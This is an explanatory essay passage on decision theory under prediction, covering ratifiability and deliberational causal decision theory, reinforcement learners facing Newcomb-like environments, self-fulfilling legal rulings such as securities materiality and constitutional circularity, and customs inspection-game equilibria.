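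Egan objects that CDT sometimes recommends an act that the agent confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. He raises the same objection in cases involving oracles. If a reliable oracle predicts that a rabid dog will bite you, you should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes. CDT can instead recommend poisoning the neighbours' dogs in the hope of avoiding the bite, which is a waste of effort. Egan admitted that he had no better theory.

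### Ratifiable choices

Jeffrey proposed a test for choices of this kind. The agent imagines that she has finally decided on an act, works out what she would then believe, and asks whether the act still has the highest expected utility given those beliefs. If it does, the decision is ratifiable. The test depends on separating the decision from the act, since someone can decide to do one thing and end up doing another.

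Jeffrey introduced the test to make EDT agree with CDT about Newcomb's problem. Once the agent has decided, she can infer from her decision what the predictor probably did. Carrying out the decision adds no further evidence, so she does better to take the extra $1,000. Taking both boxes is therefore the only ratifiable choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey later conceded that the two theories still disagree in some cases. Other philosophers, including Harper and Paul Weirich, combined ratifiability with CDT's way of calculating expected utility.

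Suppose the office never errs and follows the suspicion rule. If the trader is sure she will hide, she is also sure that the office predicted it. She then expects hiding to cost 70, so declaring looks better. If she is sure she will declare, she expects hiding to cost only 10, so hiding looks better. Neither act is ratifiable, and the same is true of the options facing the man in Damascus and Paul. Once Paul has firmly decided not to press the button, he has good evidence that pressing it would be safe.

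This can happen even if the office sometimes predicts wrongly. Hiding fails the test if the office predicted hiding for more than half of the traders who hide, and declaring fails if the office predicted hiding for fewer than half of the traders who declare. In the earlier example with a hundred traders, the office predicted hiding for exactly half of the hiders, which puts the cost at 40. Hiding just passes because it ties with declaring.

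Under the easy-target rule, both acts are ratifiable if the office never errs. A trader who is sure she will hide expects to pay 10 instead of 40, and one who is sure she will declare expects that hiding would have cost her 70. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call decisions self-reinforcing if expecting them makes them better, and self-frustrating if expecting them makes them worse.

The trader therefore has no ratifiable act under one rule and two under the other. The philosophers Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett have tried to solve this problem with degrees of ratifiability. An act's degree is the amount by which it beats the alternative, given that the agent performs it. Under the suspicion rule, hiding scores 40 − 70 = −30 and declaring scores 10 − 40 = −30, so the two acts tie. If her duty were 45, hiding would score −25 and declaring −35, so she should hide, though she would then expect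 to pay 70.

Jack Spencer objects that this proposal can forbid an option that the agent is going to take and that has the best prospects given that she takes it. This happens under the easy-target rule if the duty is 35. Hiding beats declaring by 25 given that the trader hides, and declaring beats hiding by 35 given that she declares. The proposal requires her to declare and pay 35, although a trader who hides expects to pay only 10.

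### Deliberation as a gradual process

Another approach gives up the assumption that the trader calculates once and then acts. Brian Skyrms and Ellery Eells studied how an agent's probabilities for her own acts change during deliberation, and Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce later used this idea to answer Egan. Let p be the trader's probability that she will hide. If the office never errs and follows the suspicion rule, CDT gives hiding an expected cost of 10 + 60p, as before. She deliberates as follows:

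1. She starts with some value of p and calculates the cost of hiding.
2. If hiding costs less than 40, she becomes more inclined to hide and raises p. If it costs more, she lowers p.
3. Because the new p changes her probability for what the office predicted, she calculates the cost again.
4. She stops when another calculation would leave p unchanged.

Suppose she starts at 0.2 and changes p by 0.01 for every unit of difference between the two costs.

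| Round | p | Cost of hiding | Cost of declaring | Change in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 22.0 | 40 | +0.180 |
| 2 | 0.380 | 32.8 | 40 | +0.072 |
| 3 | 0.452 | 37.1 | 40 | +0.029 |
| 4 | 0.481 | 38.8 | 40 | +0.012 |

Each round removes 60 per cent of the remaining distance to 0.5, where both acts cost 40. If she started at 0.9, hiding would cost 64, and p would fall towards 0.5. But p settles there only if she changes her mind in small enough steps. If she moved p by 0.04 per unit of difference in cost, she would overshoot 0.5 by more each time and end up alternating between certainty that she will hide and certainty that she will declare.

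Paul's deliberation works the same way. As he leans towards pressing the button, he becomes more confident that he is a psychopath, and pressing looks worse. Suppose a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to him, dying is worth −990 and leaving things alone is worth 0. If all pressers are psychopaths and nobody else is, pressing is worth 10 − 1,000p, where p is his probability of pressing, so he settles at p = 0.01. This is close to Egan's verdict that he should not press, and CDT recommends pressing only when Paul is almost certain that he won't. Someone who thinks pressing is plainly irrational may still wonder why it should look as good as refraining when p is 0.01.

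Under the easy-target rule, hiding costs 10p + 70(1 − p) = 70 − 60p. This also equals 40, the cost of declaring, at p = 0.5, but now the trader moves away from that point. If she starts at 0.45, hiding costs 43, so she becomes less inclined to hide. That raises the cost of hiding further, until she is certain that she will declare and pay 40. If she starts at 0.55, hiding costs 37 and becomes cheaper each round, until she is certain that she will hide and expects to pay 10. A small difference in her initial inclination, which she may have no good reason for, decides whether she expects to pay 10 or 40.

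A trader who ends up declaring under this rule has made no mistake by CDT's standards, because the office foresaw that she would declare and hiding would therefore cost her 70. FixDT would have let her compare the two stable beliefs and adopt the one under which she pays less, but in deliberational CDT her first inclination determines which one she reaches. Deliberational CDT also requires her to have probabilities for her own acts throughout, so it is unavailable to anyone who agrees with Spohn and Levi that a person can't have such probabilities while deliberating.

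EDT doesn't need a starting point. Under the suspicion rule, the trader compares a cost of 70 for hiding with 40 for declaring, so she declares. Under the easy-target rule, she compares 10 with 40, so she hides. Each act is the cheaper one for a trader whose choice the office always predicts correctly. The suspicion case is still uncomfortable, because once she has decided to declare, she is sure that the office predicted it and that hiding this shipment would cost her only 10. She declares anyway, for the same reason that she would leave the second box in Newcomb's problem.

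### Does the Psychopath Button refute CDT?

Many people would like a theory on which Paul should not press the button but Newcomb's agent should take both boxes. *Egan and Agents* tries to get this from EDT. It proposes that an agent consider some feature of the world that matters to her, that she cannot affect, and that her acts are evidence about. She supposes first that the feature is present, then that it is absent. Either way, the feature is already settled, so at least one of the acts she is comparing would give her misleading evidence about it. If this test shows that EDT would mislead her, she should replace her conditional probabilities with fictitious ones that are the same for every act.

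In the Newcomb version of the customs case, this gives a definite answer, since hiding saves 10 whatever common probability she uses. In the original version under the suspicion rule, she should hide if the common probability of predicted hiding is 0.1 and declare if it is 0.9. Requiring a common probability therefore isn't enough to settle cases where the better act depends on its value. The proposal also needs a reason to keep EDT's ordinary probabilities for Paul.

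It may be impossible to resolve unstable decisions without giving up other plausible views. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites an argument by Borchert and Spencer that solutions to these decisions are hard to reconcile with two-boxing. It also cites Gallow's argument that removing the instability requires rejecting the sure-thing principle, a form of dominance reasoning.

Some defenders of CDT deny that Egan has found a counterexample. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* argues that Egan and CDT evaluate the act using inconsistent descriptions of Paul's situation. In Mary's case, Egan's readers are presumably imagining that she has shot or is about to, while CDT's 0.8 applies to someone who will probably never shoot. The paper accepts that CDT can still recommend unratifiable acts, which is a problem for a theory of how people form intentions. Bales (2020) thinks the objection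 fails if we accept a particular view of what an agent's options are and a popular account of intentions. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) also denies that the button refutes CDT.

Ahmed (2010) is a more surprising ally, since he supports EDT. He argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. This seems right about the basic disagreement between CDT and EDT, but Egan's cases also show that deciding to do something can remove the reason for doing it. Paul loses his reason for pressing as soon as he decides to press, while a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem still has her reason after she decides.

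### Acting at the balance point

A trader whose deliberation stops at a probability of 0.5 still has to do something with her shipment. Arntzenius and Joyce both accept that she may regret whichever act results, but Arntzenius holds that this regret counts against the act's rationality, and Joyce denies it. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation is supposed to end in an option, and that a probability of one half is not an option she can take at the customs desk.

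The costs also differ from what she expected. Suppose many traders reach the balance point under the suspicion rule, half of them then hide, and the office foresees which half. Those who hide pay 70 on average and those who declare pay 40, so the overall average is 55, though each trader had expected 40 from either act. The expected 40 for hiding was an average of 70 and 10, but a hider would face the 10 only if the office mispredicted her choice.

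A defender of CDT can reply that 40 was the right estimate for a trader who didn't yet know what she would choose. When she notices herself filling in a false declaration, she has learned something and should go back to deliberating. This reply is consistent, but it means she can act only by running out of time or by failing to notice what she is doing.

Tossing a coin would help if the office couldn't foresee how it would land. The office would then be as likely to have predicted hiding as declaring, whichever way the coin fell. Hiding would still have an expected cost of 40 after the toss, so the trader would have no reason to go back on the result. The decision to toss is therefore ratifiable, although neither act is. The coin saves her 15 compared with the average of 55. But at the balance point, both acts already have an expected cost of 40 under CDT, so by that theory she should not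 pay even 1 for the coin.

The trader can avoid the difficulty by declaring, which costs 40 with or without a coin. The man in Damascus has no such safe option. Suppose survival is worth 10 to him, death is worth 0, and Death can foresee his choice unless he makes it by tossing a coin. At the balance point, CDT values each city at 5 and the toss at 5, so he won't pay 1 to use the coin. He then chooses a city and Death is waiting for him. Paying for the toss would have given him an expected value of 4. Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) uses the problem of paying for a randomizing device against CDT.

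CDT's supporters can answer that Death is already in one city or the other. As far as the man knows, each city gives him an even chance of avoiding Death, and so does the coin, so he gains nothing by paying for it. The critic points out that he also knows Death will be in whichever city he picks without the coin. The two sides disagree about whether he may use that knowledge to evaluate his pick. They disagree much less if he doubts that Death can foresee how he breaks ties, because an unpredictable whim is as good as a coin.

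Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer argue that someone who can predict a CDT agent can use this weakness to take her money. For example, suppose a broker at the port offers the trader two sealed envelopes, charges 10 for either, and lets her buy at most one. The night before, he put 30 in each envelope he predicted she would not buy. His predictions are right three times in four, whatever she does.

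- **What CDT recommends.** The broker predicted at most one purchase, so at least one envelope contains 30. The trader's probabilities that the left and right envelopes are full therefore add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 0.5. That envelope is worth at least 15 to her, so she pays 10 for it and expects to gain at least 5.
- **What happens on average.** The broker foresaw three quarters of the purchases and left those envelopes empty. An envelope that she buys therefore contains 30 only a quarter of the time. It is worth 7.5 on average, so she loses 2.5.

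Two-boxers could say that nobody had offered them a million dollars, but this trader has no similar excuse, since she could have walked away without losing anything. Deliberating gradually doesn't prevent her loss either. As she leans towards the left envelope, the right one looks better, and when she is equally inclined towards both, she still values each at 15 or more.

Her defenders can reply that refusing to buy is not ratifiable, because if she were sure she would refuse, both envelopes would probably be full. She could also beat the broker by tossing a coin he couldn't predict to choose an envelope, which would then be full at least half the time. And if she knew about the broker a day earlier, then under CDT she should bind herself not to trade with him, just as she should sign the carrier's contract in Newcomb's problem. None of this helps a trader who has no coin and learns about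 the broker only when she meets him. She has to accept either that a predictable loss can be rational or that her probabilities should reflect what her purchase reveals, as EDT holds.

### Learning in an environment that predicts the learner

Many of these arguments concern an agent who knows the response rule and reasons about it. A reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards by trial and error, does not need to know the rule. A value-based learner estimates the reward from each act, usually takes the act with the highest estimate, and corrects its estimates as rewards come in. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what such learners end up doing when the environment responds to their policy, the probabilities with which they choose each act.

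The motivating example is a self-driving car. If a test assigns careful and aggressive driving to random days, and other drivers can't tell which is which, careful driving may look clearly better. But once drivers learn that a certain kind of car is always careful, they may cut it off more often. Journeys would then take longer than the test suggested, and some of the safety benefit would disappear.

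Their main theorem assumes that the learner becomes greedy in the limit, so that it almost always takes an act whose estimated value is close to the highest. It also assumes that if the learner's policy settles down, its estimates become accurate for that policy. Under these assumptions, any policy the learner settles on is ratifiable, meaning that every act the policy sometimes chooses is one of the best available, given that the environment is responding to that policy. Otherwise a better act would eventually have a higher estimated value, and the learner would move towards it.

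In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. In the paper's version, a learner gets 10 if it always takes one box and 5 if it always takes both, so it can't settle on the policy with the higher reward. This result requires the learner to keep trying every act. If it stops, it may settle on one box because it never finds out how much more it would get by taking both.

The customs case shows why such a learner can miss the best policy. Suppose the office knows that a learning program hides with probability p but can't foresee each choice, and predicts hiding with the same probability. As before, hiding costs 10 + 60p under the suspicion rule and 70 − 60p under the easy-target rule. The policy's average cost also depends on how often the program hides.

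| Probability of hiding | Average cost, suspicion rule | Average cost, easy-target rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 36.25 | 43.75 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 70 | 10 |

Under the suspicion rule, the best policy is to hide a quarter of the time. But at that rate hiding costs only 25, less than declaring, so the program hides more often. The office then becomes more suspicious, until hiding and declaring cost the same when the program hides half the time. Each of the program's estimates can be accurate for its current policy without showing that hiding more will make hiding more expensive. Under the easy-target rule, the program may settle on always hiding, which is best, or on always declaring, because whenever it tries hiding, the office still expects it to declare.

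A continuous environment always has a ratifiable policy, by a fixed-point argument like the earlier one for public forecasts, but the learner may not reach it. A common type, the ε-greedy learner, takes the act that currently looks best and occasionally tries another at random. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy learner can't follow that policy because it nearly always chooses the city that currently looks best, so its policy never settles. Death expects it in that city each time, so it gets almost no reward, while an even mixture would average 5 out of a possible 10.

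A softmax learner does better because its choice probabilities vary smoothly with the estimated values. It starts by choosing almost at random and gradually favours the act with the highest estimated value. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of Death in Damascus in which being caught in Aleppo is less bad. There, the best policy is also the only ratifiable one, and it goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3. The learner reliably found this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But they also constructed a three-act problem in which a softmax learner that reduces its randomness slowly almost surely never settles, although a ratifiable policy exists. Their experiments suggest, but do not prove, that the same happens in rock-paper-scissors when a loss costs ten times what a win gains and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities.

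An obvious remedy is to evaluate whole policies instead of single acts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built to do this. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that can't assume any of their models of the world is exactly right. When such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to several possibilities, it keeps them all and judges each policy by its worst expected result across them.

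The agent was tested on a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. It took only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when the accuracy was lower, which was optimal. The threshold is the same as in the trader's Newcomb problem because the stakes have the same ratio. But the agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. It succeeded by comparing policies, which an ordinary expected-value maximizer could also do with the same information. The paper says in a single sentence that the approach also works in Death in Damascus, but gives no results.

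The worst-case rule would matter to a trader who didn't know which rule the office followed. For any probability of hiding, her average costs under the office's two possible rules add up to 80, so the higher one is at least 40. She can guarantee an average cost of 40 by always declaring, or by hiding exactly half the time. That protects her from paying 70 to a suspicious office, but she gives up the chance to pay 10 to one that goes after easy targets.

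Aryal and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in a separate experiment, where the agent did learn but nothing predicted its choices. It chose between two slot machines, and the better-paying one might carry a small risk of a disastrous loss. In worlds where that risk was almost always present, the cautious agent's median regret (its shortfall against the best policy) was 9.6, compared with 609.6 for a Bayesian agent that wrongly thought the risk was rare. In worlds where the risk was rare, the cautious agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right probability.

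## When the expected verdict changes the costs it is meant to weigh

In the customs cases so far, the trader's expectations could change how the office responded, but not the amounts at stake. Courts and regulators often decide by weighing costs and benefits, and people who expect a particular decision may act in ways that change those costs and benefits before the authority weighs them.

Suppose a court has to decide whether customs may demand a declaration for small parcels. It will uphold the demand if declaring a parcel costs a typical trader less than 30, and otherwise strike it down. Declaring costs 40 at present, but traders who expect to declare parcels for years can buy software that brings the cost down to 25, including the price of the software. The loop has four steps:

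1. The traders forecast the verdict.
2. If they expect the court to uphold the demand, they buy the software. If they expect the court to strike it down, they don't.
3. By the day of the hearing, declaring costs 25 in the first case and 40 in the second.
4. The court weighs the cost it finds, so it upholds the demand in the first case and strikes it down in the second.

Either forecast comes true, and the court measures the burden correctly in both cases. Such a loop can also make a forecast false. If manufacturers stop using a dangerous part because they expect a regulator to ban it, the regulator may find too little harm left to justify a ban.

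### Law as prediction

Clients pay lawyers for the first step of the loop, predicting what a court will do. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes made such predictions the basis of a theory of law. He observed that courts can call on the whole power of the state, so people want to know when they risk coming up against it. By "the law" he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make someone suffer for doing or failing to do certain things.

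Holmes wanted to keep law apart from morality, so he advised his audience to look at the law as a bad man would, caring only about the material consequences. A bad man sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount. To him, a duty to keep a contract means only that he must pay damages if he breaks it. Holmes also thought the law records a people's moral development, so he wasn't recommending this outlook as a way to live.

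The trader in the customs case is a "bad man" in Holmes's sense, because she treats the duty and the penalty as two prices.

Holmes also denied that anyone could work out the courts' decisions by logic alone. He thought judges weigh competing interests, often without realizing it, and that a slight change in the public's habits of mind could reopen much of the law. If he was right, anyone forecasting the courts is partly forecasting public opinion, which may depend on what people expect the courts to do.

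The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that prediction can't be the whole of law, because it leaves out the judge's point of view. In *Persistent Questions*, the first chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he points out that a judge who punishes an offender takes the rule as her guide and the breach as her reason. She doesn't read the rule as a prediction that she and her colleagues will probably punish offenders, although a spectator might.

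Predicting her own verdict would not help a judge reach it. Suppose she resolves to decide whatever she predicts she will decide. If she predicts that she will find for customs, she will, and the prediction will be correct. The same is true if she predicts that she will find for the trader. Like Bob at the chasm, she has more than one consistent forecast, but unlike him she has no stake in the outcome to help her choose. She needs a reason that doesn't depend on her forecast, such as what the statute requires. A judge in a lower court can sensibly forecast how an appeal court would treat her ruling, but then the appeal court is the authority and she is an agent. Judges of the highest court can't do even this, because there is no court above them.

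Hart gives a second argument in a later chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*. He imagines a game that acquires an official scorer whose rulings are final. A player who states the score is still applying the scoring rule, as the scorer is, but her statement has no official standing. If the scorer disagrees, it would be absurd to call her statement a false prediction. Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. In that game, players could only predict what the scorer will say, and the scorer could not be right or wrong.

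A trader can accept these arguments and still forecast. Hart accepts that people who follow rules also assume that courts will behave predictably. He objects that prediction theories overlook the many people who also use the law as a standard to guide their own conduct and criticize other people's. A trader may declare her shipment because the law requires it, without calculating the chance of an inspection. If she does calculate it, Hart's objection doesn't make her figures less accurate, but they don't explain why a court that finds her goods is entitled to punish her.

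Hart also concedes that rules do not settle every case. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car, and someone has to choose. In such cases, he says, individuals can only predict what the courts will decide and adjust their behaviour accordingly. The law deliberately leaves many questions open by using standards like reasonable care, and people may learn what a standard required only after they have fallen short of it. The loop is most likely to appear under these standards, because a court deciding what is reasonable has to look at how people behave and what it costs them.

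The dispute between Holmes and Hart continues. In *Prediction Theories of Law and the Internal Point of View*, Green thinks Hart's basic reason for rejecting prediction theories was his belief that law can't exist unless officials treat its rules as binding standards. A prediction theory doesn't require officials to do this, and Green thinks that under such a theory it is even morally suspect for them to talk as if they did. He sees this as an important challenge to Hart's tradition rather than an oversight by the theory's supporters.

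### A licence that creates its own market

Copyright is a clear example of a self-confirming loop. An American court deciding whether someone may copy a work without permission considers, among other things, how the copying affects the market for the work. Suppose that companies photocopy journal articles for their researchers, and that nobody knows whether a court would allow it. A licence costs 30 a year. Copying without one costs nothing if the court would allow it and 100 if it wouldn't. A company that puts the probability of an unfavourable ruling at q buys a licence if q is above 0.3, because the expected cost of copying without one, 100q, is then more than 30.

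The court compares the public benefit of free copying, worth 20 per company, with the publisher's loss. Each company that copies costs the publisher 5 in lost subscriptions. If companies usually buy licences, a company that copies without one also costs the publisher the licence fee.

| Probability companies give to an unfavourable ruling | What they do | Publisher's loss per unlicensed company | Ruling |
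|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Copy freely, so no licensing market develops | 5 | Copying is allowed |
| Above 0.3 | Buy licences | 35 | Copying needs a licence |

The forecast that the court will rule against copying is easier to fulfil, because a company may buy a licence even if it believes the court would probably allow copying. If it puts the risk of an adverse ruling at 0.35, copying has an expected cost of 35, which is more than the fee. When enough companies reason like this, they create the market that makes unlicensed copying harmful. The court then rules against a practice that most of them had believed was lawful, and that may have been lawful when they started paying.

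A publisher can take advantage of this caution by charging less at first, which improves its chances of a ruling that lets it charge everyone. If it lowers the fee to 20, companies that put the risk at only 0.25 will buy licences. The loss from unlicensed copying is then 25, still more than the benefit of 20.

The court could break the loop by ignoring lost fees and counting only lost subscriptions. The loss would then be 5 whatever the companies had expected, and the court would allow copying. But some companies would buy licenses even if nobody feared a lawsuit, perhaps because the publisher's copies are clearer or easier to search. A court that ignored those fees would underestimate the harm. To separate them from fees paid out of fear of a lawsuit, the court would have to know how many companies would have paid if they had expected no ruling. Heitzig's oracle needed a similar baseline,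 and it is just as hard to observe here.

### Rulings that become true

A ruling can also confirm itself by changing what people believe. Under American securities law, a company is liable for a false statement only if the statement was material. A statement passes this test if there was a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable investor deciding whether to invest. Couture (2015) argues in *Materiality and a Theory of Legal Circularity* that rulings on this question can be self-fulfilling.

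Suppose an executive calls something a good asset, and a court rules that no reasonable investor would rely on such a vague remark. Executives can now make similar remarks without risking liability, so investors have a reason to ignore those remarks. A later court that asks whether reasonable investors rely on them will correctly answer that they don't, even if the first court was wrong.

One of Couture's examples is a 1997 case about Centel, which had said that a planned auction of the company was going smoothly. A federal appeals court held the statement immaterial because everybody knows that sellers describe things optimistically. Judge Richard Posner added that where optimism is normal, candour can mislead, since investors who heard the plain truth would assume that things were even worse. The legal scholar Donald Langevoort doubted that everybody had understood "smoothly" this way,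 though after the ruling investors had good reason to discount such statements.

The effect can also run in the other direction. Couture quotes Stephen Choi and Adam Pritchard, who imagine a court that widens the definition of materiality to protect careless investors. Investors who know they have more legal protection may become less sceptical, and later judges may then find that they need it. The strict rule and the generous one can therefore each produce the kind of investor it was designed for. A rule's fit with the behaviour of investors who have lived under it is only weak evidence that it was the better rule to adopt.

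Couture calls this pattern legal circularity and proposes a two-part test for it. A legal doctrine is potentially circular if:

1. it refers to the behaviour or attitude of some person or group, real or hypothetical; and
2. that person or group takes earlier rulings on the doctrine into account, or would do so if hypothetical, when choosing the behaviour or forming the attitude.

Several other doctrines pass, and some that look similar fail.

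| What the court asks | Do earlier rulings affect the answer? |
|---|---|
| Did the person searched have a reasonable expectation of privacy? | Yes, people can learn from them where to expect privacy |
| Did the government upset an owner's reasonable expectations about an investment? | Yes, owners can learn which losses the state must compensate |
| Could the defendant have expected to face a lawsuit in this state? | Yes, defendants can learn which dealings expose them to one |
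| Does the punishment offend society's current standards of decency? | Yes, if people come to accept the punishments that courts allow |
| Would a reasonable employee find this workplace abusive? | Probably not, since employees don't judge this by reading cases |
| Did the defendant reasonably believe that her life was in danger? | Probably not, for a similar reason |

Even within a single doctrine, the expected verdict may change only some of the facts to be weighed. Courts often treat small errors in a company's accounts as immaterial. As Couture notes, these rulings don't affect whether investors care about a small sum. But they may well affect whether investors can trust a figure to be exact, because a company that can't be liable for small errors has less reason to avoid them.

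In legal circularity, an earlier ruling changes the facts that a later court has to assess, whereas in circular reasoning someone uses a conclusion to support itself. Legal circularity is also harder to undo than ordinary precedent. A court can overrule a precedent as a mistake, but if the ruling has changed how investors behave, a court that looks at the question afresh will reach the same answer. Couture therefore describes circularity as "far stickier". That seems right as long as courts only observe what investors do. If a court announced that it would hold companies liable for vague optimism, it could give investors a reason to trust such statements again.

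### Do rulings really change expectations?

The second part of Couture's test treats real and hypothetical people differently, which affects what evidence a court needs. If the reasonable investor is hypothetical, a court can assume that she knows the case law. Courts already expect her to understand diversification, taxation and the time value of money, and they expect a state official to know which constitutional rights earlier cases have clearly established. Assuming this knowledge closes the loop between the court's rulings and her expectations, even if actual investors have never heard of the Centel case.

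Among real people, a mistaken ruling about what the public expects can make itself true only if enough of them learn about it and change their minds. Suppose that courts protect privacy in a certain kind of place if more than half of the public expects it there. 60 per cent do, but a court misjudges public opinion and rules that fewer than half do. If the ruling persuades more than one in six of that 60 per cent to stop expecting privacy, the share falls below half and the court's finding becomes true. If 90 per cent had expected privacy, the ruling would have to persuade more than four in nine of them. A mistaken ruling is therefore much more likely to fulfil itself where opinion was divided.

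A survey by Stefan Padfield, which Couture cites, gives some idea of how far real investors follow the courts. Padfield asked investors about statements from four cases in which judges had held that no reasonable investor could find the statements material. Between 33 and 84 per cent of respondents considered them material. The courts had already ruled, so if 84 per cent of investors still thought a statement mattered, the ruling had persuaded at most 16 per cent to ignore it. Where only 33 per cent thought so, the ruling could have persuaded up to 67 per cent, though those investors may never have thought the statement important.

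The survey is better evidence that the judges misdescribed ordinary investors than that rulings have no effect on them. It doesn't compare opinions before and after a ruling, and respondents who knew nothing of the cases could hardly have reacted to them. Professional investors advised by lawyers might respond more. The rulings may also be hard to learn from, since several scholars Couture cites complain that materiality decisions depend too heavily on the facts of each case to offer much guidance.

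Whether judges reason this way is also uncertain. Couture found no court that had explicitly recognized the circularity of materiality. Judges cite long lists of earlier cases when they dismiss a statement as immaterial, and one 1997 decision listed eight. They may be assuming that investors have learned from those cases. But they may also be using the cases as a rule of thumb, or following other judges to save effort, and the opinions would look much the same whatever the reason.

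Couture nevertheless recommends that courts openly embrace the circularity of materiality. Under her framework, they would weigh the risk of entrenching a wrong rule, the effects of greater predictability, and the change in their own role from describing investors to instructing them. She considers the risk of entrenching a wrong rule slight because the materiality rule mainly serves to coordinate companies and investors, who need to agree on which statements count, much as drivers need to agree on a side of the road. Her recommendation is conditional on investors receiving better education about materiality, and she would have courts take on this role only if the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, hasn't provided guidance.

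The comparison with coordination is limited because drivers do equally well on the left or the right, while a rule on vague optimism also determines who pays when the optimism was false. Jennifer O'Hare, another scholar whom Couture discusses, objects that such rulings amount to a warning not to believe what companies say, which defeats the purpose of laws meant to make those statements trustworthy. The choice between the two stable forecasts under the easy-target rule mattered to the traders for the same reason.

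### A constitution that means what people think it means

The stakes are higher when the ruling concerns a constitution. Abramowicz, in *Constitutional Circularity* (2001), suggests that the United States Supreme Court sometimes treats a constitutional provision's meaning as depending partly on how citizens currently understand it. A decision directly changes only what the Court says the provision means. But if the public believes the Court, the decision also changes the public's understanding, and so may change the meaning itself.

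This would explain how a court can have reason to follow a precedent it doubts. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Court preserved the central holding of *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision, although some justices in the majority appeared to doubt that *Roe* had been correct. Michael Stokes Paulsen concluded that following precedent is only a policy, and that Congress could abolish it by statute and make the courts decide the abortion question afresh. Abramowicz replies that a court deciding it afresh might still have to consider precedent. If people have understood the Constitution in a certain way since *Roe*, then *Roe* may be part of what makes that interpretation correct, even if it was a mistake in 1973.

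Abramowicz presents this as an undercurrent in the Court's decisions, not an established doctrine, and he neither endorses nor condemns it. He acknowledges the danger that judges will find their own preferences in what they claim the public believes, though he thinks constitutional law is already so indeterminate that circularity need not make this worse. The argument is limited because it requires the public to have accepted the ruling. If a decision still divides people decades later, a court can't easily claim that its prophecy has come true. Even when public understanding rests on a ruling, the Court can overrule it, as it did with *Roe* and *Casey* in 2022.

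### When the authority has costs of its own

In the legal examples, a court weighs costs and benefits that fall on other people. An inspector also has costs of her own, and the agents' choices change what she gains by inspecting. So far a response rule has described the customs office's behaviour without explaining it. Suppose an inspection costs the office 20, finding a hidden shipment is worth 100 to it, and it chooses whichever option is worth more. As before, declaring costs the trader 40, and a hidden shipment costs her 100 if customs finds it.

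| | Trader's cost if inspected | Trader's cost if not inspected | Office's gain from inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare | 40 | 40 | −20 |
| Hide | 100 | 0 | 80 |

The two sides can't both settle on a fixed choice. If every trader hides, the office gains by inspecting every shipment, so the traders would do better to declare. If they all declare, each inspection wastes 20, so the office would do better to stop inspecting. Once it stops, traders can hide without being caught, so they would do better to hide again.

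In the only stable outcome, or equilibrium, traders hide a share h of shipments that leaves customs indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. Customs inspects a share p that leaves traders indifferent between hiding and not hiding.

Office's gain from an inspection: 100h − 20 = 0, so h = 0.2

Trader's comparison: 100p = 40, so p = 0.4

Traders hide a fifth of shipments and the office inspects two fifths. In the equations, the traders' costs determine how often the office inspects, and the office's costs determine how often the traders hide.

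If the government doubles the penalty to 200, the trader's comparison becomes 200p = 40, so the inspection rate falls by half, to 0.2. The penalty doesn't appear in the office's equation, so traders still hide 20 per cent of shipments, or 200 out of 1,000. The office used to find 80 of these and now finds 40, so the number that get through rises from 120 to 160.

A trader who expects the penalty to deter hiding is treating the inspection rate as fixed. The inspection rate also depends on the duty. If the government raises the duty from 40 to 60, traders gain more by hiding, but in equilibrium they hide no more than before, and the office inspects 60 per cent of shipments instead of 40 per cent. With the duty at 40, a scanner that halves the cost of an inspection reduces hiding to 10 per cent and leaves the inspection rate at 40 per cent.

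The earlier assumption that duties are spread evenly between 30 and 50 explains why exactly a fifth of shipments are hidden, which traders' indifference alone would not. The fifth of traders with duties above 46 hide their shipments, and the rest declare them. The office inspects 46 per cent of shipments, which it can choose by lot. If the penalty doubles, the inspection rate falls to 23 per cent and the same traders hide.

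The result depends more on two other assumptions. The first is that the penalty doesn't affect the office's own payoffs. If the office keeps the fines, so that doubling the penalty also doubles the value of a find to 200, hiding falls to 10 per cent. The second is that the office has enough inspectors. If it doesn't, a higher penalty can deter a great deal of hiding. Suppose the office can inspect at most 30 per cent of shipments. With a penalty of 100, the expected penalty for hiding is at most 30, so everyone hides. With a penalty of 200, it can reach 60, which is enough to bring hiding back down to 20 per cent.

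Hart's law-abiding traders change the result in another way. Suppose 90 per cent of traders declare because the law requires it and never compare the costs. Even if all the others hide, an inspection is worth only 10 on average and costs 20, so the office doesn't inspect anyone. The remaining 10 per cent hide freely, and raising the penalty won't deter them. Holmes's bad man therefore can't forecast the office's behaviour from the penalties alone, because he also has to know how many other bad men there are.

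The office could escape the equilibrium if it could commit to an inspection rate in advance, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. If it announces that it will inspect 41 per cent of shipments, and traders believe it, hiding costs them 41 on average and everyone declares. With the doubled penalty, 21 per cent would be enough. The promise is hard to keep, because once everyone declares, the office loses 20 on every inspection.

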